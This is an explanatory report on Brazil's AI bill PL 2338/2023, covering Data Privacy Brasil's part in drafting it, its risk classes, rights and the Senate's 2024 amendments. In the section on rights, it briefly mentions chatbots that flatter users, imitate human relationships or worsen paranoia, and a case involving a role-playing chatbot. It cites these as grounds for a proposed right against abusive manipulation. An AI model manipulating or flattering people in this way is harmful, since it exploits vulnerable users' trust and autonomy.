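# Marina Meira, Data Privacy Brasil and the risk-based approach in Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023

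## What is PL 2338/2023, and how are Marina Meira and Data Privacy Brasil connected with it?

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazilian business and government. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it on 3 May 2023. The Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill would prohibit some uses of AI as an "excessive risk" and attach extra duties to others as "high risk". It would also give people rights against the companies and public bodies whose AI systems affect them. Senators rewrote parts of the bill before approving it, so which version a commentary discusses depends on its date. In this report, "the 2023 text" means the bill as Pacheco introduced it, and "the Senate text" means the version approved in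 December 2024.

Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian digital-rights organisation, was arguing about AI legislation before PL 2338/2023 existed, and it published a long comparative study of the bill in 2023. The lawyer Marina Meira coordinated projects there. Her connection with the bill is through the organisation, and it is looser than one might assume from her place in the staff credits.

### Bill 21/2020 and the commission of jurists

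Congress already had several AI bills when the Senate began work on a new draft. Bill 21/2020 had advanced the furthest, having passed the Chamber of Deputies in 2021. It consisted mainly of general principles about what AI should respect or promote, with little on who had which duties or who would check compliance.

Data Privacy Brasil (2021) objected to that design in a technical note on the bill. Until then, most governments had dealt with AI through soft law, meaning non-binding ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct. Bill 21/2020 looked like a step towards binding law, but the organisation argued that it kept the main weakness of soft law, because a statute made up almost entirely of principles gives an authority nothing definite to enforce. The organisation also considered the bill unbalanced. Under Article 3, anyone interpreting the law had to consider innovation,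 competitiveness, growth and human development, and the organisation wanted an express reference to fundamental rights added.

The organisation still wanted principles, but combined with stricter rules. It wrote that strict lists of permitted and forbidden practices, backed by state sanctions, had also proved insufficient in the past, and that principles can guide developers while regulators are still learning how a technology works. Among other things, it proposed a principle of precaution. As an uncertain risk turns into a threat of harm to fundamental rights, the people deploying the system lose discretion and must adopt more safeguards, and in the gravest cases the use becomes illegitimate. This proposal, made more than a year before PL 2338/2023, was already a rough scale of risk with a prohibition at the top.

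Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that in 2021 and 2022 many companies wanted a law that set out principles but did not regulate risk. Data Privacy Brasil disagreed, telling senators at public hearings that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for excessive and high risks.

On 17 February 2022 Pacheco created a commission of jurists, known as CJSUBIA, to draft a replacement for the Chamber's text. According to a transcript from Brazil's Senate (Senado Federal), its draft was to replace three pending bills, 21/2020, 5.051/2019 and 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The chairman's speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), lists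 Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, among the members.

The commission first met on 30 March 2022 and, according to the official justification of PL 2338/2023, heard more than seventy specialists. One hearing panel dealt entirely with grades of risk, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle. The programme, in a Senado Federal transcript, gave each guest fifteen minutes and listed Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil, along with academics, a data scientist and a researcher from another digital-rights group. Data Privacy Brasil therefore had a member on the commission as well as a guest on the panel about risk, the subject that later became the core of the bill.

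On 6 December 2022 the commission presented its final report, which fills pages 4 to 915 of a supplement to the Senate's official journal, according to a Senado Federal record. Most of the report is the evidence and reasoning behind a draft of 45 articles. At the closing session, according to another Senado Federal transcript, the commission said it hoped it had done neither too much nor too little. The Brazilian Report's *AI regulation still lagging in Brazil* (2023) found the proposals stalled in the Senate while ChatGPT was gathering its first 100 million users. Pacheco then introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023.

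### Regulation by risk and regulation by rights

Two ideas about how to regulate AI run through the draft and through most of what Data Privacy Brasil has written on it.

Under a risk-based approach, legal duties grow with the risk that a use of AI poses. *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) describes this as calibrating the weight of regulation to the level of risk in a given context. A program that screens job applicants would carry many more duties than one that sorts holiday photographs. Lawyers also call the approach asymmetric regulation, because companies in the same industry or supply chain can face quite different burdens. It appeals to businesses because harmless products avoid heavy paperwork, but somebody has to judge the risk before anyone knows which duties apply.

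A rights-based approach gives enforceable rights to the people AI systems affect, such as the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system and the right to be free from unlawful discrimination. They can invoke these rights whether or not anyone has labelled the system dangerous. But such a right often comes into play only when a person notices the problem and complains, which is hard to do when the system works out of sight.

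The commission said it aimed to combine rights for everyone affected with obligations on developers and users that increase with risk. Bioni and colleagues share that aim but call reconciling the two "difficult". The main question in their study is whether the bill reconciles them.

### Data Privacy Brasil's part in the draft

Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a school offering courses on privacy and data protection. A non-profit research association developed alongside it, and the two merged in 2023. Its work includes research, training, consultancy and lobbying for digital rights. The 2021 note on Bill 21/2020 lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now among the association's funders. The Luminate Foundation, Eko and the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation, funded the project behind *Key Themes in AI Regulation*.

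Data Privacy Brasil is assessing a text that it helped to write. Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli, who direct the organisation with Bioni, say that it "participated in drafting the text" through Bioni's contributions to the commission. The connection was public from the start. When the bill was introduced, *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Zanatta and Bioni, 2023) praised its focus on rights and on high risks, and quoted Bioni both as director of the organisation and as a member of the commission.

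This affects how much weight Data Privacy Brasil's judgements of the bill deserve. Bioni, who helped shape the draft, concludes with his colleagues that PL 2338/2023 is closer to the international trend than any other Brazilian bill. The finding may well be right, and readers can check it against the texts, but it is not an outside opinion. The organisation's criticisms deserve rather more weight because they run against its interest. In the same study, Bioni and colleagues criticise the 2023 text for leaving collective interests, such as work and the environment, out of its express framework for impact assessments. They also call the bill "still rather reactive" because it lacks a chapter setting out a public programme with institutions to run it. In 2024 the organisation campaigned against police use of remote facial recognition, which the Senate text nonetheless permits in several situations.

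### Marina Meira and the question of authorship

Meira came to Data Privacy Brasil from consumer law and children's rights. The organisation's undated profile *Marina Meira* describes her as a law graduate of the University of São Paulo and general projects coordinator of the research association, where she also ran a project on digital identity. Before that, she worked on the legal team of Children and Consumption, a programme of the Alana Institute, which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. She also worked at Idec, a consumer protection institute, and coordinated a working group at the São Paulo section of the Brazilian bar association on the defence of children and adolescents online.

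Meira wrote a chapter with Isabella Henriques and Pedro Hartung on the prohibition of microtargeted advertising to children, in a 2021 book from ITS Rio, a technology and society institute in Rio de Janeiro. In 2022 she wrote a report with eight others on children's data in Brazil and Argentina, published by Data Privacy Brasil, Instituto Alana and ADC, an Argentine civil rights association.

That report predates the bill, but it covers both risk and rights. It uses a classification from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that divides online risks to children into content, conduct, contact and consumption risks. Consumption risks include profiling and targeted marketing. The report then discusses the principle of the child's best interests in international law. The UN committee on children's rights interprets this principle partly as a procedural rule that anyone making a decision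 that affects children must first assess its likely impact on them. The nine authors infer that an organisation handling children's data may need to prepare an impact report. They also question data protection policies that leave individuals to defend themselves, and look to collective legal action as an alternative. PL 2338/2023 would require a similar study, the algorithmic impact assessment, for high-risk AI, but this similarity does not show that Meira contributed to the bill.

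No signed article or interview by Meira on PL 2338/2023 has turned up, nor an episode of Dadocracia, the organisation's podcast, in which she discusses it, though one may exist. *Key Themes in AI Regulation* lists her among eight researchers, but on a general staff page that also includes the directors and the communications and finance teams, so the listing does not establish that she worked on the study. Bioni, Marina Garrote (a different person from Meira) and Paula Guedes wrote it. Meira co-wrote the texts on children. The interpretations of the bill are those of the people who signed them or, where nobody signed, of Data Privacy Brasil.

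By September 2025 her name no longer appeared in the organisation's team list.

### The bill in Congress

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, says in his report that every AI proposal before the Senate then moved forward together with the bill. He published a preliminary report in June 2024 after reviewing hundreds of amendments.

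The largest institutional change came that summer, when senators dropped the idea of a single central authority and chose a network in which existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products and aviation, keep responsibility for their own fields. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the national data protection authority, the ANPD, would supervise this system. Zanatta and Rielli note that businesses in many industries had pressed for the sectoral arrangement because they feared concentrating power in a new agency.

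Other changes weakened the bill's protections. On 28 November 2024, Gomes proposed a version with lighter obligations for high-risk activities. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, he removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in drafting impact reports. Data Privacy Brasil publicly protested that the bill was being diluted. Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to remove the copyright rules and the remaining provisions on work as well. He argued that the work provisions would create bureaucracy and slow the adoption of AI. Gomes rejected both amendments. Well-known musicians and actors had supported the copyright rules, and some of them came to the Senate to watch the vote.

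The committee approved the text unanimously on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it five days later. Data Privacy Brasil had protested the week before the committee vote, but it now called the consensus very positive and urged both houses to pass the bill without weakening it. Its leaders evidently thought the core of the 2023 text had survived, especially the grading of obligations by risk.

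In the Chamber of Deputies, the bill went to a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur. Data Privacy Brasil sent the committee's advisers a set of redrafted articles, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). One proposal would add a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI, whatever the system's risk level. The document cites X, LinkedIn and Meta, which had begun to use their users' data this way by default.

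The Chamber has moved slowly since. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote, and Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The Senate's agreement matters because the bill has to return there if the Chamber amends it. Ribeiro was still writing his report at the time, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been put off until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies would still have no general AI law but would have to meet the electoral court's strict and immediate requirements for the campaign.

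Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. No vote had been reported by early December 2026, so the Senate text is the last version that either house is known to have approved.

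## How does the bill sort AI systems by risk?

Bioni and colleagues picture the bill's classes as a pyramid, with prohibited excessive-risk uses at the top, high-risk uses in the middle and all other uses at the base. The bill defines only the top two classes, as do the EU's AI Act and a Chilean bill.

*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) sets out the risk classification in Articles 13 to 18, and the Senate text does so in Articles 12 to 16. Both versions classify a system mainly by its use. The same text-analysis program could be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and low-risk when a shop uses it to sort customer emails.

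### The preliminary assessment

Article 13 of the 2023 text requires a preliminary assessment of every AI system before it reaches the market or enters service. The supplier, meaning whoever develops the system and offers it under their own name, carries out the assessment and determines the risk class. If the system is high risk, the supplier must share the assessment with the authority. Otherwise, the supplier must keep a documented record, which the authority can examine later. The authority may also reclassify a system after giving notice. In his justification for the bill, Pacheco calls this division of responsibility co-regulation.

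The Senate text made this assessment voluntary. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil-society organisations, quotes the new Article 12 in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, its briefing for deputies. Under that article, a company "may" carry out the assessment. Doing so counts as good practice and can bring benefits, such as priority when the company seeks a conformity assessment. Sector regulators can decide when a simplified check is enough or when none is needed. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to make it clearer that the assessment is optional, according to a Senado Federal record.

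The coalition wants the assessment to be compulsory again, with simpler checks or exemptions for small firms and startups. It argues that this would not hold back innovation, because Article 1 already exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The argument for a compulsory assessment is a good one, because a company that suspects its product is high-risk has a reason not to assess it, and a voluntary check does little to change that. Zanatta and Rielli list the optional assessment among the things the Senate retained from the jurists' draft, but do not mention that it used to be compulsory.

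### Excessive risk

Article 14 of the 2023 text prohibits three uses of AI. The first is the use of subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety. The second is exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to lead its members into such behaviour. The third is the use by public authorities of a universal score for people's social behaviour or personality to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, their access to goods, services and public policies. Article 15 restricts remote biometric identification by the police.

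Article 13 of the Senate text keeps versions of all these bans and adds bans on systems for producing child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons, and systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. The Senate was stricter than the jurists on this last use, which the 2023 text had classed as high-risk.

Some of these bans may be narrower than they look. Article 1 exempts systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, which seems to cover most autonomous weapons. Data Privacy Brasil proposed in September 2025 that the exemption at least require due process and respect for the law's principles. The ban on predicting crime also overlaps with an entry in the high-risk list that permits administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling individuals. The coalition would move that entry into the prohibited class.

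Another difficulty is that several of the Senate's bans apply to systems "with the purpose of" doing something harmful, whereas the 2023 text prohibited subliminal techniques with a harmful "objective or effect". Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that purpose is subjective and hard to prove. It gives the example of a tool that can generate child abuse images although nobody built it for that. Zanatta and Rielli read the bans more broadly. They think Article 13 forbids distributing chatbots that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and cite the case of a 14-year-old in the United States who died after using one compulsively. But the company behind such a chatbot would surely reply that its purpose was entertainment. The Senate text does require developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, which partly addresses the objection.

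### High risk

Article 17 of the 2023 text lists fourteen high-risk uses, and Article 14 of the Senate text lists twelve. The right-hand column below follows Zanatta and Rielli's summary of the text the committee approved on 5 December 2024. Senado Federal records only one change from the final vote five days later, an adjustment to the wording of Article 44.

| Area | 2023 text, Article 17 | Senate text, Article 14 |
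|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety devices in traffic control, water and electricity supply | Same areas, if the system is decisive and the danger significant |
| Education | Access to institutions; evaluation and monitoring of students | Systems that are a determining factor in admissions, decisive evaluations or monitoring (safety monitoring excluded) |
| Work | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks, performance | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance and behaviour |
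| Essential services | Eligibility for services and benefits | Largely the same |
| Credit | Credit scores and capacity to take on debt | No entry |
| Emergencies | Dispatch and priority of response | Classification and priority of calls |
| Justice | Help for courts in investigating facts and applying the law | Same, if freedoms or democracy are at risk; administrative tasks excluded |
| Autonomous vehicles | Where they could endanger people | In public areas, where the danger is significant |
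| Health | Health applications in general | Aids to diagnosis and procedures that pose significant risks |
| Biometrics | Identification systems | Emotion recognition |
| Predicting crime by individuals | Risk assessments by authorities | Moved to the prohibited uses |
| Police analysis | Searches for patterns in large datasets | Largely the same |
| Administrative investigations | Credibility of evidence; prediction of offences by profiling | Largely the same |
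| Borders | Migration management and border control | Decisions on admitting people to the country |

Most of the 2023 entries cover a whole field of activity, while many of the Senate's apply only where the system is decisive or the danger significant. The narrower wording excludes many minor tools, such as a program that schedules hospital appointments. Someone also has to judge what is "decisive" or "significant", and the Senate text does not require the company to record that judgement in a preliminary assessment.

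The coalition asks deputies to restore credit scoring to the list. It cites studies that find a high risk of unfair discrimination and argues that people often need credit to exercise other rights. It also wants to restore large-scale recommender systems that internet companies design to maximise the time people spend on them. The 2023 text had no such entry, so this one presumably comes from an intermediate draft.

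### How the list can change

Bioni and colleagues treat risk as dependent on context, which changes over time. A list written in 2023 would soon miss new uses, but a law without a list would leave companies unsure how their systems would be classified. The researchers therefore favour an illustrative list, together with qualitative and quantitative criteria for updating it. Their example criteria, drawn from laws and proposals in several countries, include scope, level of automation, explainability, the amount of data processed and the potential impact on individuals.

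Article 18 of the 2023 text lists nine criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list or even to the prohibited list, and the authority needs only one of them to do so. Several concern whether the harm would be serious, discriminatory or hard to reverse, and whether a similar system has caused harm before. Others concern the number and vulnerability of the people affected, how opaque the system is, and how easily the data identify someone. The level of automation is not among the nine. One criterion is simply that a system could negatively affect the use of a service, so the criteria would hardly restrain the authority. The procedure would restrain it more, because the authority must first consult the sector regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

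Articles 15 and 16 of the Senate text govern new high-risk uses. The authorities must consider how likely and severe the harm would be, again after public participation and an impact analysis. Sector regulators handle the technical side in their own markets, while the coordinating authority keeps the law's application consistent. The affected industries can comment, and new entries may come with a transition period. Zanatta and Rielli call it "crucial" that this power survives. They report pressure, possibly backed by the federal government, to loosen the opening words of Article 15.

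In the last days before the committee vote, Gomes, the rapporteur, removed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the Article 15 criteria for adding uses to the list. A new Article 77 leaves the regulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including AI that moderates and recommends it, to separate legislation. These two changes would make it much harder for a regulator to add recommender systems to the list on its own initiative.

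### What each class has to do

Even suppliers and operators of systems in the residual class have duties. Article 19 of the 2023 text requires everyone who supplies or operates an AI system to be open with the people who interact with it, manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law and keep the system secure. Article 31 adds a duty to report serious incidents.

For high-risk systems, Article 20 adds technical documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, and measures to make results explainable. The people supervising the system must be able to ignore its output or switch it off. Articles 22 to 26 require an algorithmic impact assessment by professionals with functional independence. These professionals identify the risks, weigh their probability and severity against the benefits, describe the measures taken to reduce the risks, and keep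 monitoring the system throughout its life. Where the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The conclusions, apart from trade secrets, are public and go into a database under Article 43.

Anyone who develops, supplies or uses an excessive-risk system faces at least a fine, and a company also faces a full or partial suspension of its activities. Under Article 27, suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems are liable for damage regardless of fault. For other systems, the bill presumes they are at fault, but they can rebut the presumption.

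The Senate text keeps the compulsory impact assessment for high-risk systems. It divides the work by each company's role in the supply chain and lets companies choose their own methodology, as long as they cover the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. Data Privacy Brasil wants a more uniform procedure, and in 2025 it asked the Chamber to remove the sector regulators' power to make their own rules for the assessment.

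The liability rules changed more. According to Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's chart of the Senate text, the ordinary rules of the civil and consumer codes would apply. A system's autonomy and level of risk would help determine the liability regime. A high-risk label would therefore no longer automatically lead to liability without fault.

### An example: admissions and grading software

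Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants to a school and marks pupils' work. Under the 2023 text both functions are high-risk, because Article 17 covers access to educational institutions and the evaluation of students. The company would have to make a preliminary assessment of the software, document and test it, prepare an impact assessment and send both assessments to the authority. The school, as operator, would share the high-risk duties. If it were a state school, Article 21 would also require it to hold a public consultation and hearing before using the software, record who used it and for what purpose, and publish the preliminary assessment. It would have to stop using the software if the risks identified in the impact assessment could not be eliminated or substantially reduced.

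If the company classified its product as low-risk office software, the authority could ask for the record, order an impact assessment as part of its investigation and reclassify the product. All the high-risk duties would then apply. The company could also face penalties if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, untrue or incomplete. Article 36 allows fines of up to 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, and the authority can suspend the system. The wrong classification would probably not protect the company if a rejected applicant sued, because a system is high-risk if Article 17 lists its use.

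Under the Senate text, whether educational software is high-risk depends on how much it affects decisions about students. A program that decides who gets a place is high-risk, and so is one that marks the exam determining whether a pupil moves up a year. A program that marks weekly spelling tests probably is not. Cases where a teacher signs off on the software's ranking are harder to classify. If the teacher almost always follows the ranking, the software is a determining factor in any ordinary sense, even though the company could say that the teacher decides.

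A company that skipped the voluntary assessment, or got it wrong, would still have to carry out an impact assessment if its software met the definition in Article 14. Rejected applicants could still ask for an explanation and a human review. But the authority might find no record that the company had considered whether the definition applied, and would have to work out how schools had used the product.

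### General-purpose and generative systems

The example assumes that the company built its software for schools, but a teacher could also ask a general chatbot to mark the essays. Bioni and colleagues argue that generative AI challenges risk-based regulation, which depends on context, because these systems serve many purposes, some of which nobody can predict. They reject the "alarmist" view that current laws and proposals therefore cannot regulate the technology, and think that suitable adaptations can address the problem.

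Under Article 13 of the 2023 text, the supplier of a general-purpose system must include the system's intended purposes in the preliminary assessment and compare them with the high-risk list. A supplier that advertises its system for marking exams would therefore have to declare a high-risk use, but one that advertises a general assistant might not, even if thousands of teachers mark exams with it. In that case, the schools would probably bear the high-risk duties as operators, although they know much less than the supplier about how the system works.

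The Senate text defines general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and generative systems, which create or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. It defines systemic risk as the potential for such systems to significantly harm individual and social fundamental rights. Generated content must carry an identifier so that people can verify its authenticity or origin, as far as current technology allows.

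An earlier version of the bill went further by requiring developers of generative systems to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity and freedom of expression before making the systems commercially available. Gomes deleted this provision shortly before the committee vote, and Zanatta and Rielli call the deletion a "substantial change". It was a significant loss because the duty applied to developers however their systems were eventually used, so it did not depend on anyone predicting that use correctly.

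### The 2024 changes and the reactions to them

Pressure on the bill came mostly from business. Brasil de Fato attributed one failed attempt to hold the committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industries, and to resistance from the right. Shortly before the vote took place, it also named Google and Meta among the opponents. Not all of industry opposed having a law. In its study of the approved text, the industry federation FIEMG (2025) complains that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty, and asks for clear regulation that encourages innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights.

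The main union federation and the data-processing workers' federation wanted specific protections for workers, and the industry bodies opposed them. Gomes weakened the provisions on work by removing the rules on mass layoffs and the guarantee that workers could take part in impact assessments. The authorities would still have to develop guidelines with the Ministry of Labour to reduce harm such as job displacement, improve health and safety, encourage collective agreements and promote training. Hiring and performance systems remain on the high-risk list, so employers who use them would still have obligations.

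Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation had protested against this weakening of the rules, described the November version as more conciliatory towards "private interests". They also warned that later changes could weaken the high-risk rules further or take away the authority's power to intervene.

Gomes justified deleting the information-integrity criteria as necessary to guarantee freedom of expression in a democratic society. When he presented the final text, he stressed that both sides supported it, naming the banking federation, a health-sector confederation and São Paulo's industry federation as well as Coalizão Direitos na Rede. This support and the final vote, in which only four senators registered their opposition, are decent evidence that the compromise was workable. They are weaker evidence that it was good for the people affected, since the coalition soon asked the Chamber to rewrite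 the articles on classification.

Data Privacy Brasil publicly supported the bill but sought changes too. Its 2025 proposals include a definition of "vulnerable group", a term the Senate text uses repeatedly but never defines. The definition would cover people at greater risk of disproportionate harm from AI because of their age, cognitive condition, or social, ethnic-racial or economic circumstances.

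## Does listing uses in the law protect people's rights?

Under the Senate text, the high-risk list determines both companies' duties and whether people can demand an explanation of a decision, contest it or ask a human to review it. If a use is missing from the list, the people affected lose those rights, which is hard to reconcile with Data Privacy Brasil's view that risk regulation should reinforce rights.

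### Rights with and without a risk class

Bioni and colleagues take data protection law as a model. It places more duties on companies whose data processing is riskier, but its basic principles bind every company. An AI law on this model would give everyone a common set of rights and use the risk class only to add more. The three researchers think the structure of the 2023 text fits this aim because it sets out people's rights alongside the matching duties and applies several of them to every AI system.

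Under that text, anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know that they are dealing with one and to have its decision explained, as well as rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention apply only if the decision has legal effects or a significant impact on the person. This condition also concerns risk, but it depends on what happened to the person, not on the product's label. If a school rejected an applicant on the advice of wrongly labelled software, the applicant could still contest the decision.

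The Senate text, as quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's September 2025 submission to the Chamber, divides the rights differently. Article 5 gives everyone three rights, whatever the level of risk: privacy and data protection, information about their interactions with AI, and freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Article 6 gives the rights to explanation, contestation and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. Even then, the explanation must respect trade secrets, and human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

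The Senate removed credit scoring from the high-risk list. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI-generated score. That person could ask for an explanation and contest the refusal under the 2023 text, but not under the Senate text unless a regulator put credit scoring back on the list. They would keep their rights under Brazil's data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. But that law helps less if a bank employee formally makes the decision.

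A company that classifies its own product too leniently causes a different problem. People keep their legal rights despite the wrong label, but to prove that the software was decisive, they need to know how it affected the decision. They would have learned this from the explanation. The missing explanation also weakens the right to non-discrimination, because people can rarely detect bias in a decision that nobody has to explain.

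In 2025, Data Privacy Brasil did not propose returning to the 2023 test of significant effects, which would be the simplest remedy. It left the rights to explanation, contestation and human review in Article 6 and suggested further rights for Article 5, which covers every system. Besides the right to object to AI training, it wants a right not to suffer abusive manipulation that harms a person's autonomy. It cites chatbots that flatter users, imitate a human relationship or worsen paranoia in some heavy users, and it expects developers to respond by making their products seem less human. The right against manipulation would cover a companion chatbot not classified as high-risk, although courts would have to decide when manipulation becomes abusive.

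### What the bans indicate

Unlike a high-risk use, a prohibited use cannot be made lawful by adding safeguards. Bioni and colleagues draw here on the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who argues for precaution when a technology could do serious harm that nobody can calculate in advance. An impact assessment helps little in such cases. The researchers infer that a law's bans show where its drafters will not compromise on a right, while its high-risk list shows how much they will demand of companies to protect people. They treat the lists as one possible indicator of whether a law has reconciled risk with rights.

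Their example of a non-negotiable case is social scoring. In 2013 the Chinese city of Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points. Residents lost 50 points for spreading malicious information on social media and gained 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition. A regulator who only weighed risks might have tried to improve such a scheme, for instance by adding appeals. The 2023 text instead bans official scoring of this kind, but only where it is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so applying the ban still involves some weighing of risks.

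The 2023 text is more permissive about police facial recognition. Although the rule appears in the section on excessive risk, Bioni and colleagues read it as a moratorium. Police could use continuous remote identification in public spaces once Congress had passed a specific law and a judge had authorised it. They could use it only to prosecute an individual for a crime carrying more than two years in prison, search for victims or missing people, or arrest someone caught in the act. The researchers cite studies showing that these systems make more mistakes with marginalised groups. By their own indicator, the bill therefore makes freedom from discrimination negotiable when police use facial recognition.

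Counting bans can also give a misleading picture of how well a bill protects rights. The Senate text has more bans than the 2023 text, but it also removed the right to an explanation for people affected by AI systems outside the high-risk class.

### Arguments about lists

The certainty that a list gives companies also helps rejected job applicants and judges, who can check the same list. A list also limits self-serving assessments, because a supplier that saves money by calling its product low-risk will find that harder to defend when the law names recruitment than when it refers only to "risks to rights".

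Business groups made most of the arguments against lists at a Senate hearing on 1 July 2024, when the temporary committee discussed the draft that Gomes had presented in June. Seven invited speakers appear in the transcript, Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Six represented companies or business associations, and none came from a digital-rights group. Senator Marcos Pontes, who had requested the hearing and chaired it, openly agreed with most of them. The hearing is a good source for industry's arguments, but it does not show how widely other Brazilians shared them.

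Pontes argued that lists go out of date. He said that a use that is high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow, and that Congress cannot amend the law every year. He wanted the statute to contain mainly principles, and a committee of regulators, companies, researchers and civil society to update tables of probability and impact. Marcelo Almeida of ABES, an association of software companies, also wanted to leave risk classification to later regulation.

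Felipe França of Conselho Digital, which represents internet companies, complained that the draft regulated technologies instead of risks. For example, it classed biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, which he thought could include an ordinary filter on a social network. Ana Bialer, speaking for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, accepted the risk-based structure but wanted clearer rules for removing systems from the high-risk list. The draft let companies ask the authorities to exclude a system but gave no criteria for the decision. The EU, by contrast, exempts some listed systems that play only a minor role. Bialer was particularly concerned about the courts, where AI can summarise case files and help reduce the backlog. The Senate later excluded administrative tasks from the entry on justice, which partly addresses her objection.

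Patricia Peck, a lawyer and member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, objected that companies invest in AI for the medium or long term, but a regulator who can update the lists might later reclassify their product as high-risk or even prohibit it. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman IA, feared that having many users would be enough to classify any model as high-risk.

These objections conflict with one another. A fixed list gives investors certainty but becomes outdated, and regulators' updates to it can surprise them. Pontes's committee would probably revise its tables often, which would do little to reassure Peck. Pontes also suggested that companies classify themselves by objective criteria and face an audit later, but that would bring back the problem of self-serving assessment. It is also hard to see how anyone could objectively measure how likely a hiring program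 is to discriminate before it has been used.

### ITS Rio's test on 110 uses

Despite its title, ITS Rio's *100 IA* applied the June 2024 draft to 110 uses of AI in Brazil. The researchers found these uses by sending inquiries to different industries, with help from the AI industry association ABRIA, and by searching Brazilian publications and particular fields such as health, farming, education and finance. Health made up 42% of the sample, agribusiness 25% and education 16%, and the researchers acknowledge that these shares do not reflect the Brazilian market. ABRIA also had a stake in the result. Its chairman, Rodrigo Scotti, told the July hearing that only large companies could afford to comply with the draft.

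The researchers judged 38 of the uses, or 35%, to be potentially high-risk. Seventeen fell under health, five under education and four under the administration of justice. Five of the draft's thirteen categories, including critical infrastructure and border control, matched none of the uses. The study does not show how the other 72 uses divided between the prohibited and residual classes.

ITS Rio concludes that the bill would impose an exceptional burden. It compares its 35% with 18% in a similar study of European uses and 10% in the EU's own 2021 impact assessment. The comparison is weak because the samples contain different products. Nearly half of ITS Rio's sample is health care, while the largest groups in the European study were marketing and sales, customer service and human resources.

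The study's examples are more useful than its percentages. One system calculates the dose of radiation for a cancer patient from medical images. Another, trained on books and scientific articles, helps doctors keep up with the literature on treatments and tests. ITS Rio argues that both could be labelled high-risk as aids to diagnosis and medical procedures, although the second is clearly less dangerous. It also argues that the label makes a product more expensive to develop and harder to finance.

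But the draft's health entry applied only where there was a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, so the literature tool would probably fall outside it. Only 17 of the roughly 46 health uses in the sample matched the entry, so the list did not cover every health use. The study is stronger evidence of unclear wording than of a list that was far too broad. The researchers had similar trouble with software that personalises teaching or manages school administration. The Senate has since narrowed several entries, and the 35% figure does not apply to the text it approved.

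### A presumption or an open list

In January 2024 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) proposed that the bill treat its lists as rebuttable presumptions. A listed use would count as high or excessive risk unless the company showed that its system did not pose that risk in a particular context. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, financed by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It praised the bill's risk-based approach, so it was not opposing regulation as such, but many of its members would presumably benefit from an easier way to avoid these classifications.

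The proposal makes some sense for high-risk uses. The maker of the literature tool could show that its product does not guide treatment, and the burden of proof would stay with the company, which has the evidence. But the people affected might have no part in the procedure. Under the Senate text, they would lose their rights to explanation, contestation and human review if the company won. They would lose much less under the 2023 text, where these rights do not depend on the risk class.

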